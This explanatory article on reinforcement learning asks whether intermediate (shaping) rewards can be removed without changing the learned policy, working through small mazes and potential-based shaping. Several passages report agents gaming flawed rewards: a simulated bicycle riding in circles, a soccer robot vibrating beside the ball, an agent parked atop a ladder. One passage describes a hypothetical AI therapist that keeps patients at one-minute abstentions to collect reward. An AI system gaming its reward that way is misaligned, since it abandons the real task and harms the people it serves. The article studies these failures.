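# Whether intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning can be removed without changing the learned policy

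## What it means to remove an intermediate reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, control robots and train language models.

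The reward that defines the task is often so rare that the agent learns slowly or not at all. Designers then add an intermediate reward for partial progress, but they still want a policy that does well on the task reward alone. Whether they can remove the intermediate reward without changing the result depends on how they remove it and what they count as the result.

### A maze of six squares

One example is a maze of six squares in two rows, with A, B and C above D, E and F, and a wall between B and E. The agent starts at A, and the run, or episode, ends when it enters the goal at F. Each square is a state, and a transition is the step from one state to the next. In each state the agent has four actions (up, down, left, right). A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. In this maze, an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, though in general an action may lead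 to any of several states with fixed probabilities. The task reward is 1 for the move that enters F and 0 for every other move.

The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the run A, B, C, F has the rewards 0, 0, 1 and a return of 0.81. A run that reaches F on the eleventh move has a return of about 0.35.

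Discounting makes the short run better here. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, has an exercise about a robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement however long it trains, because every escape has a return of exactly 1, whether the robot walks straight out or wanders for an hour.

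A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state, and the Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. In the maze, the highest possible values are 1 for C and E, 0.9 for B and D, and 0.81 for A.

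At A, both "right" and "down" have a Q-value of 0.81 under optimal play, because the routes through B and D are equally long. Because of this tie, the maze has more than one optimal policy. One always goes right at A, another always goes down, and a third chooses between them with equal probability. Any policy that puts all its probability on the actions with the highest Q-value is optimal, and all optimal policies have the same values.

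### Why a reward at the goal teaches slowly

Two families of learning algorithm recur in the cases ahead, and a reward that arrives only at the goal slows both.

Value-based methods estimate Q-values and then act on the estimates. The best known is Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. After taking a in s, receiving the reward r and arriving in s′, the agent makes the update

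Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α, say 0.1, sets how far the old estimate moves. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, built from the reward just received and the best estimate at the next state. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry and now and then a random one, so that it goes on exploring. If it keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink suitably, the table converges to the optimal Q-values.

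Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, with adjustable parameters θ. The agent runs the policy, records what it did, and changes the parameters in the direction that makes each action taken more probable, by an amount proportional to the return that followed:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, G is the return from that point on, and ∇ log π points in the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. The baseline b is a typical return for the state, and subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The update makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than usual and less likely otherwise.

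Suppose the agent has never reached the goal, so every reward so far is 0. A Q-table that started at zero stays at zero, and the estimated policy gradient is zero because every return is zero. Nothing changes until the agent reaches the goal by chance, and one-step Q-learning then updates only the entry for the last move. When the agent later repeats the move before that one, its entry gains value too, and so on back towards the start.

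Sutton and Barto measured this in a maze of 47 states with a reward of 1 at the goal. The first episode took about 1,700 steps. After that, plain Q-learning added roughly one correct move to its policy per episode and needed about 25 episodes to come close to the best route. An agent that also learned a model of the maze, and replayed 50 remembered moves after each real one, needed three episodes. So a good part of the delay came from the algorithm, and replaying remembered moves removed it. The first 1,700 steps were still the same for every agent, since no method can pass back a reward that it has not yet found. Random wandering eventually finds the goal in a 47-state maze, but it may never do so in a task that takes thousands of correct moves. Bahrpeyma (2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the field's central obstacles in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping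 in Reinforcement Learning*.

An intermediate reward, written F, addresses this by rewarding the agent earlier. The agent trains on the sum of the task reward and F, but people still judge it by the task reward alone. F is also commonly called a shaping reward, a term that goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted.

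Sutton and Barto advise against giving intermediate rewards. They think the reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how, because an agent rewarded for taking its opponent's pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. They would rather put a designer's hints into the initial policy or the initial value estimates. Many designers use intermediate rewards anyway, so it matters what happens when they remove them.

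### Freezing, switching off and fading

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.1 to the six-square maze for each entry into B. Going right from A is now worth 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, and going down is still worth 0.81. A Q-learning agent that trains long enough will learn these values and go right.

The designer can stop training at this point, freeze the policy and deploy it with no rewards at all. The agent's behaviour does not change, because a frozen policy chooses actions from the state alone, and the reward affected it only through the training updates. Turner (2022) stresses this in *Reward is not the optimization target* for policy-gradient algorithms that learn without a model of their surroundings, where reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The score drops from 0.91 to 0.81, but only because the bonus no longer counts towards it. If the intermediate reward has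 taught the agent a bad habit, the frozen agent keeps it.

Alternatively, the designer can switch the bonus off and continue training. Every later update uses only the task reward, but the learner starts from the table of values it learned with the bonus. Each time the agent goes right from A, the update moves the entry 0.91 towards 0.81. With α = 0.1, the entry drops to 0.90 after one such update and to about 0.82 after twenty. By the convergence result for Q-learning, the bonus's effect on the estimates eventually disappears, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent that has stopped exploring may never retry the actions whose old estimates are wrong.

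Fading is between these two. The designer trains on the task reward plus wF and gradually lowers the weight w from 1 to 0 during training, so the reward changes in many small steps instead of one large one. How well this works in practice has to be judged from cases where designers have tried it.

### Optimal policies, rankings and learned policies

The strictest test of the reward itself, leaving the learner aside, is whether the set of optimal policies is the same with F as without it. Theorists call this property policy invariance. The bonus at B fails this test, because going right, going down and tossing a coin are all optimal at A without the bonus, but only going right is optimal with it. This does no harm here, since going right is also optimal for the task. A designer only needs every policy that is optimal with the bonus to be optimal without it, which is a somewhat weaker condition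 than policy invariance.

One can also compare how rewards rank all policies, including the bad ones. This ranking can change while the set of optimal policies stays the same. For example, if a penalty of 1 for walking into a wall replaces the bonus at B, the optimal policies remain optimal and keep their return of 0.81, because they never walk into walls. A clumsy policy that, at A, pushes against the outer wall half the time and otherwise heads for the goal through B has a return of about 0.74 on the task. A second policy, which paces between A and B forever, has a return of 0. The penalty lowers the clumsy policy's return to about −0.17 and leaves the pacing policy's at 0, so a policy that always reaches the goal eventually now ranks below one that never does.

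The ranking of imperfect policies would not matter for an agent that learned perfectly. But real training passes through many imperfect policies and usually stops at one, so their ranking can affect which policy is learned. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes reward changes that leave the best actions in each state the same. Such changes can reset the optimal values of states arbitrarily and can also change the values of inferior actions.

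Keeping the whole ranking of policies allows far fewer changes to the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a theorem of Skalse and Abate that two rewards rank all policies alike only if they differ by a combination of three operations. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing the expected reward. The third is potential-based shaping, discussed in its own section below, which rewards changes in a number assigned to each state. Shaping preserves the ranking because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

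If an intermediate reward F preserves the optimal policies for every task in a given world, it also preserves the ranking of all policies, so the two standards coincide. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a short proof. When the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. Every policy therefore collects the same expected return from F. Adding F to any other task adds that same constant to every policy's return, which cannot change their ranking. The proof doesn't apply to the wall penalty, which suits one particular maze and would change the optimal policy on a task that rewarded the agent for touching walls.

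Neither standard determines which policy the agent will have when training stops. Sutton and Barto give an example in which two methods learn different policies from the same reward, only because their learning rules differ. An agent must cross a grid beside a cliff. Its reward is -1 per step and -100 for a fall, and it takes a random action one time in ten. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off. Sarsa is closely related, but its update uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Both methods would end up on the optimal path if the random actions gradually died out.

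Ties produce the same effect with a single learning rule. After the designer switches off the bonus at B in the six-square maze, the Q-learning agent's entry for going right falls towards 0.81, which is already the value of its entry for going down. The entry for going right is still slightly larger at every finite step, so the agent still prefers to go right at A. Fading the bonus out gives the same result, because going right has the higher value at every bonus weight above zero. A policy-gradient learner isn't pushed to change routes either, because both routes bring the same return and so its updates favour neither on average. By symmetry, an agent that had never received the bonus would settle on the route through D as often as the one through B.

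The bonus has therefore changed the learned policy in a way that more training on the task reward will not undo. This change does not make the agent any worse at the task as the reward defines it. It would do harm if the routes differed in a way that the task reward leaves out, for example if the floor at B were wet, and a designer who had checked only that the policy was optimal would not notice the problem.

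## A bicycle that rode in circles: agents whose intermediate reward was left in place

A bonus of 0.1 for entering B in the six-square maze did no harm, but a bonus of 0.2 would. An agent that enters B and goes on to the goal has a return of 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. An agent that paces between A and B forever collects 0.2 on every second move, for a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.05. Pacing is therefore the best policy, as it is for any bonus above 0.19. If the designer freezes that policy and removes the bonus, the agent still never reaches the goal.

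Researchers have reported similar loops in larger tasks, where the arithmetic is harder to do in advance. The best-known case is a simulated bicycle.

### Learning to balance

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) required their agent first to keep a bicycle upright, and then to do so while riding to a goal 1,000 metres away.

At each time step the agent observes how far the bicycle is leaning, how fast the lean is changing and whether that change is speeding up, as well as the angle of the handlebars and how fast they are turning. It then chooses one of three turning forces for the handlebars and one of three sideways positions for the rider's weight, which makes nine possible actions. The weight matters because a cyclist at speed often turns by leaning and hardly moves the handlebars. Randløv (1998) notes in *Hvordan lærer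 man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that the simulated bicycle has a vertical front fork, which made the equations easier to derive and the bicycle harder to ride.

When the task was only to balance, the agent's only reward was a punishment for falling over. If it turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and falls, any of the three turns may have caused the fall. Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), an extension of the Sarsa method from the cliff example, which assigns part of the punishment to each recent choice. Whenever the agent takes an action in a state, the algorithm raises a number called the trace for that state-action pair, then multiplies it by γλ at every later step. When a punishment arrives, every Q-value changes in proportion to its trace. With Randløv and Alstrøm's settings, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95,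 a trace halves in about eleven steps.

In one training run, the agent's longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. Later in training, it could stay up for 30 or 40 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm considered the task mastered once an agent had balanced for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average.

A reward for the outcome was therefore enough to teach balance without rewarding partial progress. An untrained agent easily finds the punishment because it falls over within a few metres, and every fall changes its Q-values. But an agent that falls after 7 metres will not reach a goal 1,000 metres away. Even if it did, at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.00004.

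*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a bicycle-riding agent that was rewarded for moving closer to a goal instead of for reaching it. The agent learned to ride in circles at varying distances from the goal, and it could collect reward indefinitely without arriving. Randløv counts it among the strengths of reinforcement learning that the trainer need not know how to ride and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. Being closer to the goal looks like a good state, so an intermediate reward for getting closer is the obvious way to help.

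### The arithmetic of one lap

Suppose the agent earns one unit of reward for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. It rides in a circle 40 metres across, with the goal outside the circle. The point on the circle nearest the goal is 40 metres closer to it than the farthest point, so the bicycle earns 40 units on the half of each lap where it approaches the goal and loses nothing on the other half. A straight ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 units in total. The agent earns the same amount in 25 laps and can keep earning more by continuing to circle.

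The reward for a lap also depends on where the circle is relative to the goal. The agent earns nothing if the goal is at the circle's centre, because its distance from the goal never changes, but it earns 10 units per lap if the goal is 5 metres off centre.

Now suppose that the agent also loses one unit for every metre it retreats. The half-lap away from the goal then cancels the 40 units earned on the other half, so the lap earns nothing without discounting. The same is true of a loop of any shape, because it ends as far from the goal as it began. Discounting stops the gain and loss from cancelling exactly, because whichever comes first counts for more. With γ = 0.99 per metre, a lap is worth about 14 units if it starts from the far point and about −14 if it starts from the near point. The theorem in the next section also rules out profitable loops for discounted returns.

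When moving away from the goal carries no penalty, discounting also affects whether circling is worth more than riding straight to the goal. A lap is about 126 metres, and the circling agent earns on average a third of a unit per metre, while an agent that heads straight for the goal earns a full unit. With γ = 0.99 per metre, the straight ride is worth about 100 units, and the circle is worth less than half of that wherever the agent starts on it. Circling is worth more only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.9996 per metre. Randløv and Alstrøm used a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, which is below that threshold unless the bicycle covered more than 25 metres in a step. If their reward worked like the one in this calculation, circling was not the agent's best policy even under the flawed reward.

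An agent may circle because it cannot yet do anything better. If it has learned to balance in a curve but not to hold a line, it earns 40 units a lap by circling. To earn more, it would have to try riding straight, which usually makes it fall. Cook's *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* mentions a reinforcement-learning bicycle that still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. Cook's own two-neuron network can ride in any desired direction, so the skill is not complicated, only hard to find by trial and error.

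On this reading, the lack of a penalty for riding away from the target did its harm during learning. It let the agent earn reward by circling, a habit that was easy to acquire and that the agent had little reason to leave. A penalty would have removed that reward, but the agent would still have had to learn to ride straight. About twenty years later, Le and Chung used a newer algorithm to train a single agent that rode a simulated bicycle to its target without shaping.

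### Payment for an event that can happen again

Ng, Harada and Russell, whose 1999 paper contains the theorem in the next section, report a similar case with a soccer robot. Possession matters in soccer, so the robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, so that it touched the ball as often as possible. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat race in which the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, without completing the lap.

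These rewards are harder to repair than the bicycle's. A designer can offset the reward for a metre of approach by penalizing a metre of retreat, but touching a ball has no such natural opposite. Penalizing the loss of contact would also penalize a robot for kicking the ball towards the goal. A simpler repair is to reward only the first touch. A group at Berkeley tried a reward of this kind, along with a distance reward, on a hunting task.

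### Hunters that used neither the axe nor the deer

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* by Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), an agent hunts deer on an 8 by 8 grid. It sees only the 5 by 5 squares around it and can carry one object at a time. It has to pick up an axe and then catch a deer, and the deer move away from it. Each completed hunt earns a reward of 100.

The agent learned through a form of Q-learning that used a neural network instead of a table. The researchers never returned it to a starting position during training, so it had to learn in one uninterrupted run. They periodically tested the current policy on 100 separate hunts, and they repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

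Some agents received a distance reward in addition to the 100 for a completed hunt. At every step they lost 0.01 times the distance to the next thing they needed, and they gained 1 for picking it up. Other agents received a one-time reward instead. They gained 1 for the first pickup and lost 100 if they dropped the object. The comparison agents received only the 100, but they started in an easier world that contained tame deer, which walked towards the agent, as well as ordinary deer, which fled. This world became harder by itself as the agent ate the tame deer and only the ordinary ones remained. Co-Reyes and colleagues call this environment shaping. They tested every agent in the original world, without tame deer.

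In the tests, one agent with the distance reward walked to the axe and then to the deer, but used neither. Another, with the one-time reward, picked up the axe and stood still. Both reached the 100-step limit for the hunt. Agents from the easier world finished within 15 steps. One of them arrived just after the deer had moved away, tried again and caught it.

The agents from the easier world scored better than those with shaped rewards on every task tested. The difference was clearest in hunting and in a factory task, where the agent has to collect wood and metal from other workers and make an axe. But besides having no distance reward, the better agents also reached their first task reward much sooner. In the factory task, an agent acting at random took an average of 908 steps to reach its first reward in the original world and 407 in the easier one.

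Removing the distance reward without changing the world would probably not have produced good hunters either. In a third task, making a salad, agents trained on the task reward alone in the original world solved none of the test cases. Agents that were returned to a starting position between attempts solved 12 per cent. The experiment shows that agents did worse with the distance reward than in an easier world, but it doesn't show whether they did worse than they would have with the task reward alone.

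Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the failures to bias in the shaped rewards, which they warn can substantially change the optimal policy. The reward sizes in the hunting task make this explanation doubtful for these agents. An agent loses 0.01 per step while standing next to the axe, gains 1 for picking it up, and gains 100 for completing a hunt. A competent hunter would collect far more than an agent that loiters, so the distance reward had not made loitering the best policy. Walking to the deer also earned the agent nothing under the stated rule, because it still needed the axe first. More likely, the agent learned to walk up to things but never went on to learn how to use them.

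In the factory task, the designers rewarded an agent only the first time it picked up a piece of metal, so that it couldn't collect reward repeatedly as the soccer robot had. The agent still kept dropping the metal and picking it up again, even though the later pickups brought no reward.

The distance reward had another weakness in a version of the axe-making task with walls, where agents trained on it without resets spent much of their time stuck in corners. They probably got stuck because the reward penalizes each step away from the target, and getting around a wall often requires such steps at first.

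### When staying at the means is the best policy

The hunters scored badly on both the shaped reward and the task reward. By contrast, Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent maximises its reward perfectly but gets the worst possible result at the task.

The example has three states. The common state has reward 0, the means to an end has reward −1, and the end itself has a large reward M. The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". From the common state, "move" takes the agent to the means with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the means, "move" always leads to the end, and from the end the agent returns to the common state. "Stay" keeps the agent in the common state or at the means. The score is the average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting.

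With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves waits about 100 steps in the common state, spends one step at the means and one at the end, and starts again. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. A designer might also reward the agent for reaching the means. Marklund and colleagues set this reward to M/20, which is 5 here, and leave the other two rewards unchanged. The table compares three policies, first in this world and then in one where the agent leaves the common state more easily.

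| Policy | Task reward per step, ε = 1/100 | Same, with 5 at the means | Task reward per step, ε = 1/10 | Same, with 5 at the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 | 8.25 | 8.75 |
| Move to the means and stay there | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When ε is 1/100, the best policy under the altered reward is to go to the means and stay there. This policy earns 5 per step in training but −1 per step on the task, which is worse than doing nothing and the lowest average any policy can have. When ε is 1/10, the same intermediate reward is harmless, and the agent keeps moving. The best policy under the altered reward changes at ε = 1/19.

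The agent can collect the reward of 5 at every step, but it can collect the final reward of 100 only about once in 102 steps, so going round yields an average of about 1 per step. Staying at the means is better whenever the reward there exceeds this average. With ε = 1/100, any reward above 0.99 is enough, so a reward of 0.5 would leave the best policy unchanged.

Marklund and colleagues chose this example because it shows a common mistake, rewarding a state according to where it leads. They define a state's value as the reward expected from that state onwards under the best policy, minus the long-run average. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, the end has a value 99 higher than the common state, and the means has a value 97 higher. The means is therefore nearly as valuable as the end, although its own reward is the lowest of the three.

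They then consider a reward that mixes the two quantities:

mixed reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × value,

where β is between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to the mixture, or multiplying it by a positive number, makes no difference to which policy is best. In the world with M = 100 and ε = 1/100, the agent stays at the means once β is slightly above 0.02, so 2 per cent of value in the mixture is about as much as this world can take.

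Their theorem makes this general for the three-state world. However small the minimum set for β, if M is then large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under the mixed reward scores −1 on the task. For a given M and ε, some range of β still does no harm, but no single β is safe in all such worlds.

The trouble comes from paying the agent for being in a valuable state, because it can then earn the payment again by staying.

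### Where the example applies

According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties of the world make it so sensitive. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them as often as it chooses. In the three-state world, the first property comes from the long wait after each visit to the end, and the second from the action "stay" at the means.

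In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder to get a key and needs the key to complete the level. In the version that Marklund and colleagues describe, the game ends when the level is complete, so the agent can collect the reward for completion only once, but it can keep collecting reward for the ladder by standing at the top forever. An agent did this in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018). The researchers had fitted the reward to data about human preferences, so no designer had chosen by hand to reward the ladder.

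Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, explains how a reward function learned from human choices ends up rewarding intermediate steps. People see two short stretches of behaviour and choose the better one, and the usual method assumes that they compare only the reward within each stretch. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid, and neither stretch gets that far. Under this assumption, people should be indifferent between the two. But real people prefer the stretch that heads towards the treasure, so the fitted reward function rewards the robot for approaching it.

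In an idealised version of this method, with unlimited data and comparisons between single moves from the same state, Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward equals the value, apart from a constant. This reward is the mixture with β = 1. In the three-state world, it keeps the agent at the means for every ε, provided M is above a low bound, about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. The easier world in the table was safe with a reward of 5 at the means, but it isn't safe with this reward.

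This depends on how people judge. They might instead rate each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. This reward would be 0 for the best action in every state and negative for the others, so an agent couldn't earn anything by going in a loop, and the optimal policies would stay the same. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility, as Marklund and colleagues report, and found that when the learned reward only approximated these ratings, agents trained on it did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

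Marklund and colleagues also describe an imaginary AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may start by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function fitted to therapists' choices would probably reward the short abstentions. A cured patient leaves, so the AI receives the reward for a cure only once. It might therefore earn the most reward by continuing to ask for one-minute abstentions and never building up to longer ones. Marklund and colleagues add that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but might then have to fix one such habit after another.

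None of this shows how common such worlds are. Marklund and colleagues prove their result about slight mixing only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to later work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of task reward and value. The video game shows that the failure can occur outside the three-state example, but not how often, and the therapist case is hypothetical.

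The two properties also don't determine by themselves whether an intermediate reward does harm. The six-square maze nearly has both, since the agent can enter F only once but can enter B any number of times. A bonus of 0.1 at B is still harmless there, because the agent discounts later bonuses and the goal is only two moves away. The hunting task lacks the first property while deer remain, since a good hunter can earn the reward of 100 repeatedly, yet the agents with shaped rewards still failed.

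## A reward for changes in potential: the theorem in a small world

The bicycle kept what it had earned for approaching the goal when it turned round and rode away, and the agent at the means could collect the same reward at every step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed an intermediate reward that the agent has to pay back. The designer first assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that usually expresses a guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives

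F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Ng and colleagues proved that adding an F of this form never changes the set of optimal policies. This holds for any task reward, any transition probabilities and any potential, including one that ranks the states in completely the wrong order. A designer can therefore take the potential from an unreliable source. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, it comes with the help of a model that processes both images and text.

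### A chain of four states

We can check the theorem by hand in a world of four states in a row, A, B, C and the goal. The agent can go right or left, and going left at A leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 10 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and nothing for any other move. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer sets the potentials to 0 at A, 2 at B and 5 at C. The goal is a final state, so its potential must be 0, as the next section explains.

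| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward F |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| C to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| C to B | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 |

On the way to the goal, the agent receives shaping rewards of 1.8, 2.5 and −5, so it is penalized on the last move even though that move is the best one in the chain. The discounted sum of these rewards from A is 1.8 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0, so the return is 8.1 with or without shaping.

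The proof of the theorem is the same cancellation in general form. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, once when the agent arrives in the state and once when it leaves, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). The term for the last state is zero if final states have potential 0. In an endless run, this term shrinks towards zero if the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ does (0.9 to the power 50 is about 0.005). This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is 0 for a run from A and −2 for a run from B.

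The policy does not affect where a run starts, so this remainder is the same for every policy. This is also true when transitions are random, because the identity holds on each run and therefore on average. Similarly, a hiker's change in altitude depends on where the hike begins and ends, not on the path.

The factor γ in the formula makes the discounted rewards cancel over a round trip. A trip from A to B and back earns 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. If the designer had used the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the same trip would earn 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, and the agent could repeat it. The same imbalance gave some of the bicycle's laps a positive total reward even when the penalty for retreating equaled the reward for approaching.

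A loop doesn't always earn zero, however. The trip from B to C and back earns 2.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 = −0.38. The agent is then back at B two steps later, so the −2 from the rest of its run is discounted by 0.81 to −1.62. The total is −2, as for every run from B. With negative potentials, a loop can even earn a positive reward. If B had a potential of −2 and the agent could stand still there, it would receive 0.2 at every step. This resembles the trap at the means, but staying forever would earn 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 in total, the same as a run from B to the goal. As Bahrpeyma points out, individual moves around a loop may have positive shaping rewards. The theorem rules out only that a policy could raise its total by looping.

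### The whole ranking survives

Under any policy, shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action a in state s. Klassen (2016) derives this for optimal play from the Bellman equation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. In that equation, an optimal Q-value equals the expected reward for the move plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward.

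| State | Right, task only | Left, task only | Right, with shaping | Left, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| B | 9 | 7.29 | 7 | 5.29 |
| C | 10 | 8.1 | 5 | 3.1 |

In each row, both actions lose the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. At C, the gap is 1.9 both before and after.

Shaping shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so unlike the wall penalty in the six-square maze, it preserves the whole ranking of policies from that start. It also preserves the differences between their returns, so a policy within 0.1 of the best possible return on the shaped reward is also within 0.1 of the best possible return on the task.

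Many algorithms maximise the return minus a penalty on the policy. An entropy term favours policies that keep some randomness. A KL penalty discourages the agent from straying far from a reference policy, using Kullback and Leibler's measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Both depend on the policy's action probabilities and not on the reward. Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and doesn't change its penalty, so the ranking by return minus penalty also stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves the ranking when there is no penalty, but can change it when there is one, because the penalty then counts for a tenth as much relative to the return.

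### Other forms of reward

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, adding F makes a suboptimal policy look optimal.

Most of this follows from the first section's argument that, if F preserves the optimal policies for every task in a given world, every policy must collect the same return from F. We can write this common return from state s as −Φ(s). The agent can start with any move, so each move from s to s′ must satisfy −Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In a world where each action has only one outcome, F therefore has the potential-based form on every possible move. Where outcomes are random, the argument fixes only the average of F over an action's outcomes, so a designer who knows the probabilities has a little more freedom in choosing F.

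The bonus of 0.1 for entering B in the six-square maze is not potential-based, because a trip from A to B and back earns 0.1, while a trip from A to D and back earns nothing. *Calculus on MDPs* turns such comparisons into a test. F is potential-based only if all two-move routes with the same start and end earn the same discounted total of F.

The bonus was harmless in the original maze because both routes were equally good. If the task also gives the agent 0.05 for entering D, the route through D becomes better, with a return of 0.86 against 0.81. The bonus raises the return of the route through B to 0.91, so an agent that learns well takes the wrong route. A similar task can be built for any F that adds different amounts to the returns of two routes the agent can choose between. The task only has to favour the route to which F adds less, by a margin smaller than the difference in F.

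Each F of another form does harm in at least one world and task, but not necessarily in every world or in the one the designer has. The converse is a warning to a designer who wants to add a reward without checking it against the particular task. A designer who can check may find that a simple bonus is fine.

The original proof also assumes that the designer knows nothing about the world, so a move might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more than this. In a maze, for example, they know that the agent cannot jump straight from state A to state F. This raises the question of whether other forms of intermediate reward would be safe if such jumps were ruled out.

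*Calculus on MDPs* shows that partial knowledge of the transitions often doesn't make other forms of shaping safe. The designer has a list of transitions that may be possible and knows that all others are impossible. The real world may allow fewer transitions than the list, for instance because of a wall the designer doesn't know about. An added reward F is safe if it preserves the optimal policies for every task reward in every world that fits the list. With discounting, bounded rewards and endless runs (a goal can be a state that the agent never leaves), potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only safe form, provided the list has what the paper calls distinguishing actions. This means that whenever a state has two possible successors, there are two different actions such that the first may lead to one successor and the second to the other. A grid with unknown walls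 satisfies this condition because each direction is a separate action.

Without distinguishing actions, a reward that is not potential-based can still leave the agent's choices unchanged. In a card game that begins with a random deal, for example, the agent's only action at the start is to accept its cards. A bonus for a good hand is not potential-based, because the agent receives it in some runs and not in others. Yet if the agent can neither avoid the deal nor return to it, the bonus cannot affect any of its choices. *Calculus on MDPs* leaves open whether the theorem holds under conditions weaker than distinguishing actions.

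### Why the exact policy gradient stays the same

If shaping leaves every comparison between policies unchanged, it is not obvious how it could help an agent learn. In policy-gradient methods, shaping often cannot help by changing the average update.

In the policy-gradient update, shaping replaces the return G with G − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting the baseline b does.

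Suppose that an agent in the chain is at C and goes right or left with equal probability. If it goes left, it then goes straight back to the goal. The return is 10 for right and 8.1 for left. The policy has a single parameter at C, and increasing it makes "right" more probable. ∇ log π is 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. The updates below use no other baseline and omit the step size.

| Potential at C | Update after right | Update after left | Average update |
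|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4.05 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −1.55 | 0.475 |
| 9.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| −10 | 10 | −9.05 | 0.475 |

The potential affects the noise around the average but not the average itself. A potential of 9.05, the mean of the two returns, removes the noise, while a potential of −10 makes it about twice as large as without shaping. The choice of potential could therefore greatly help or hurt a learner with few samples.

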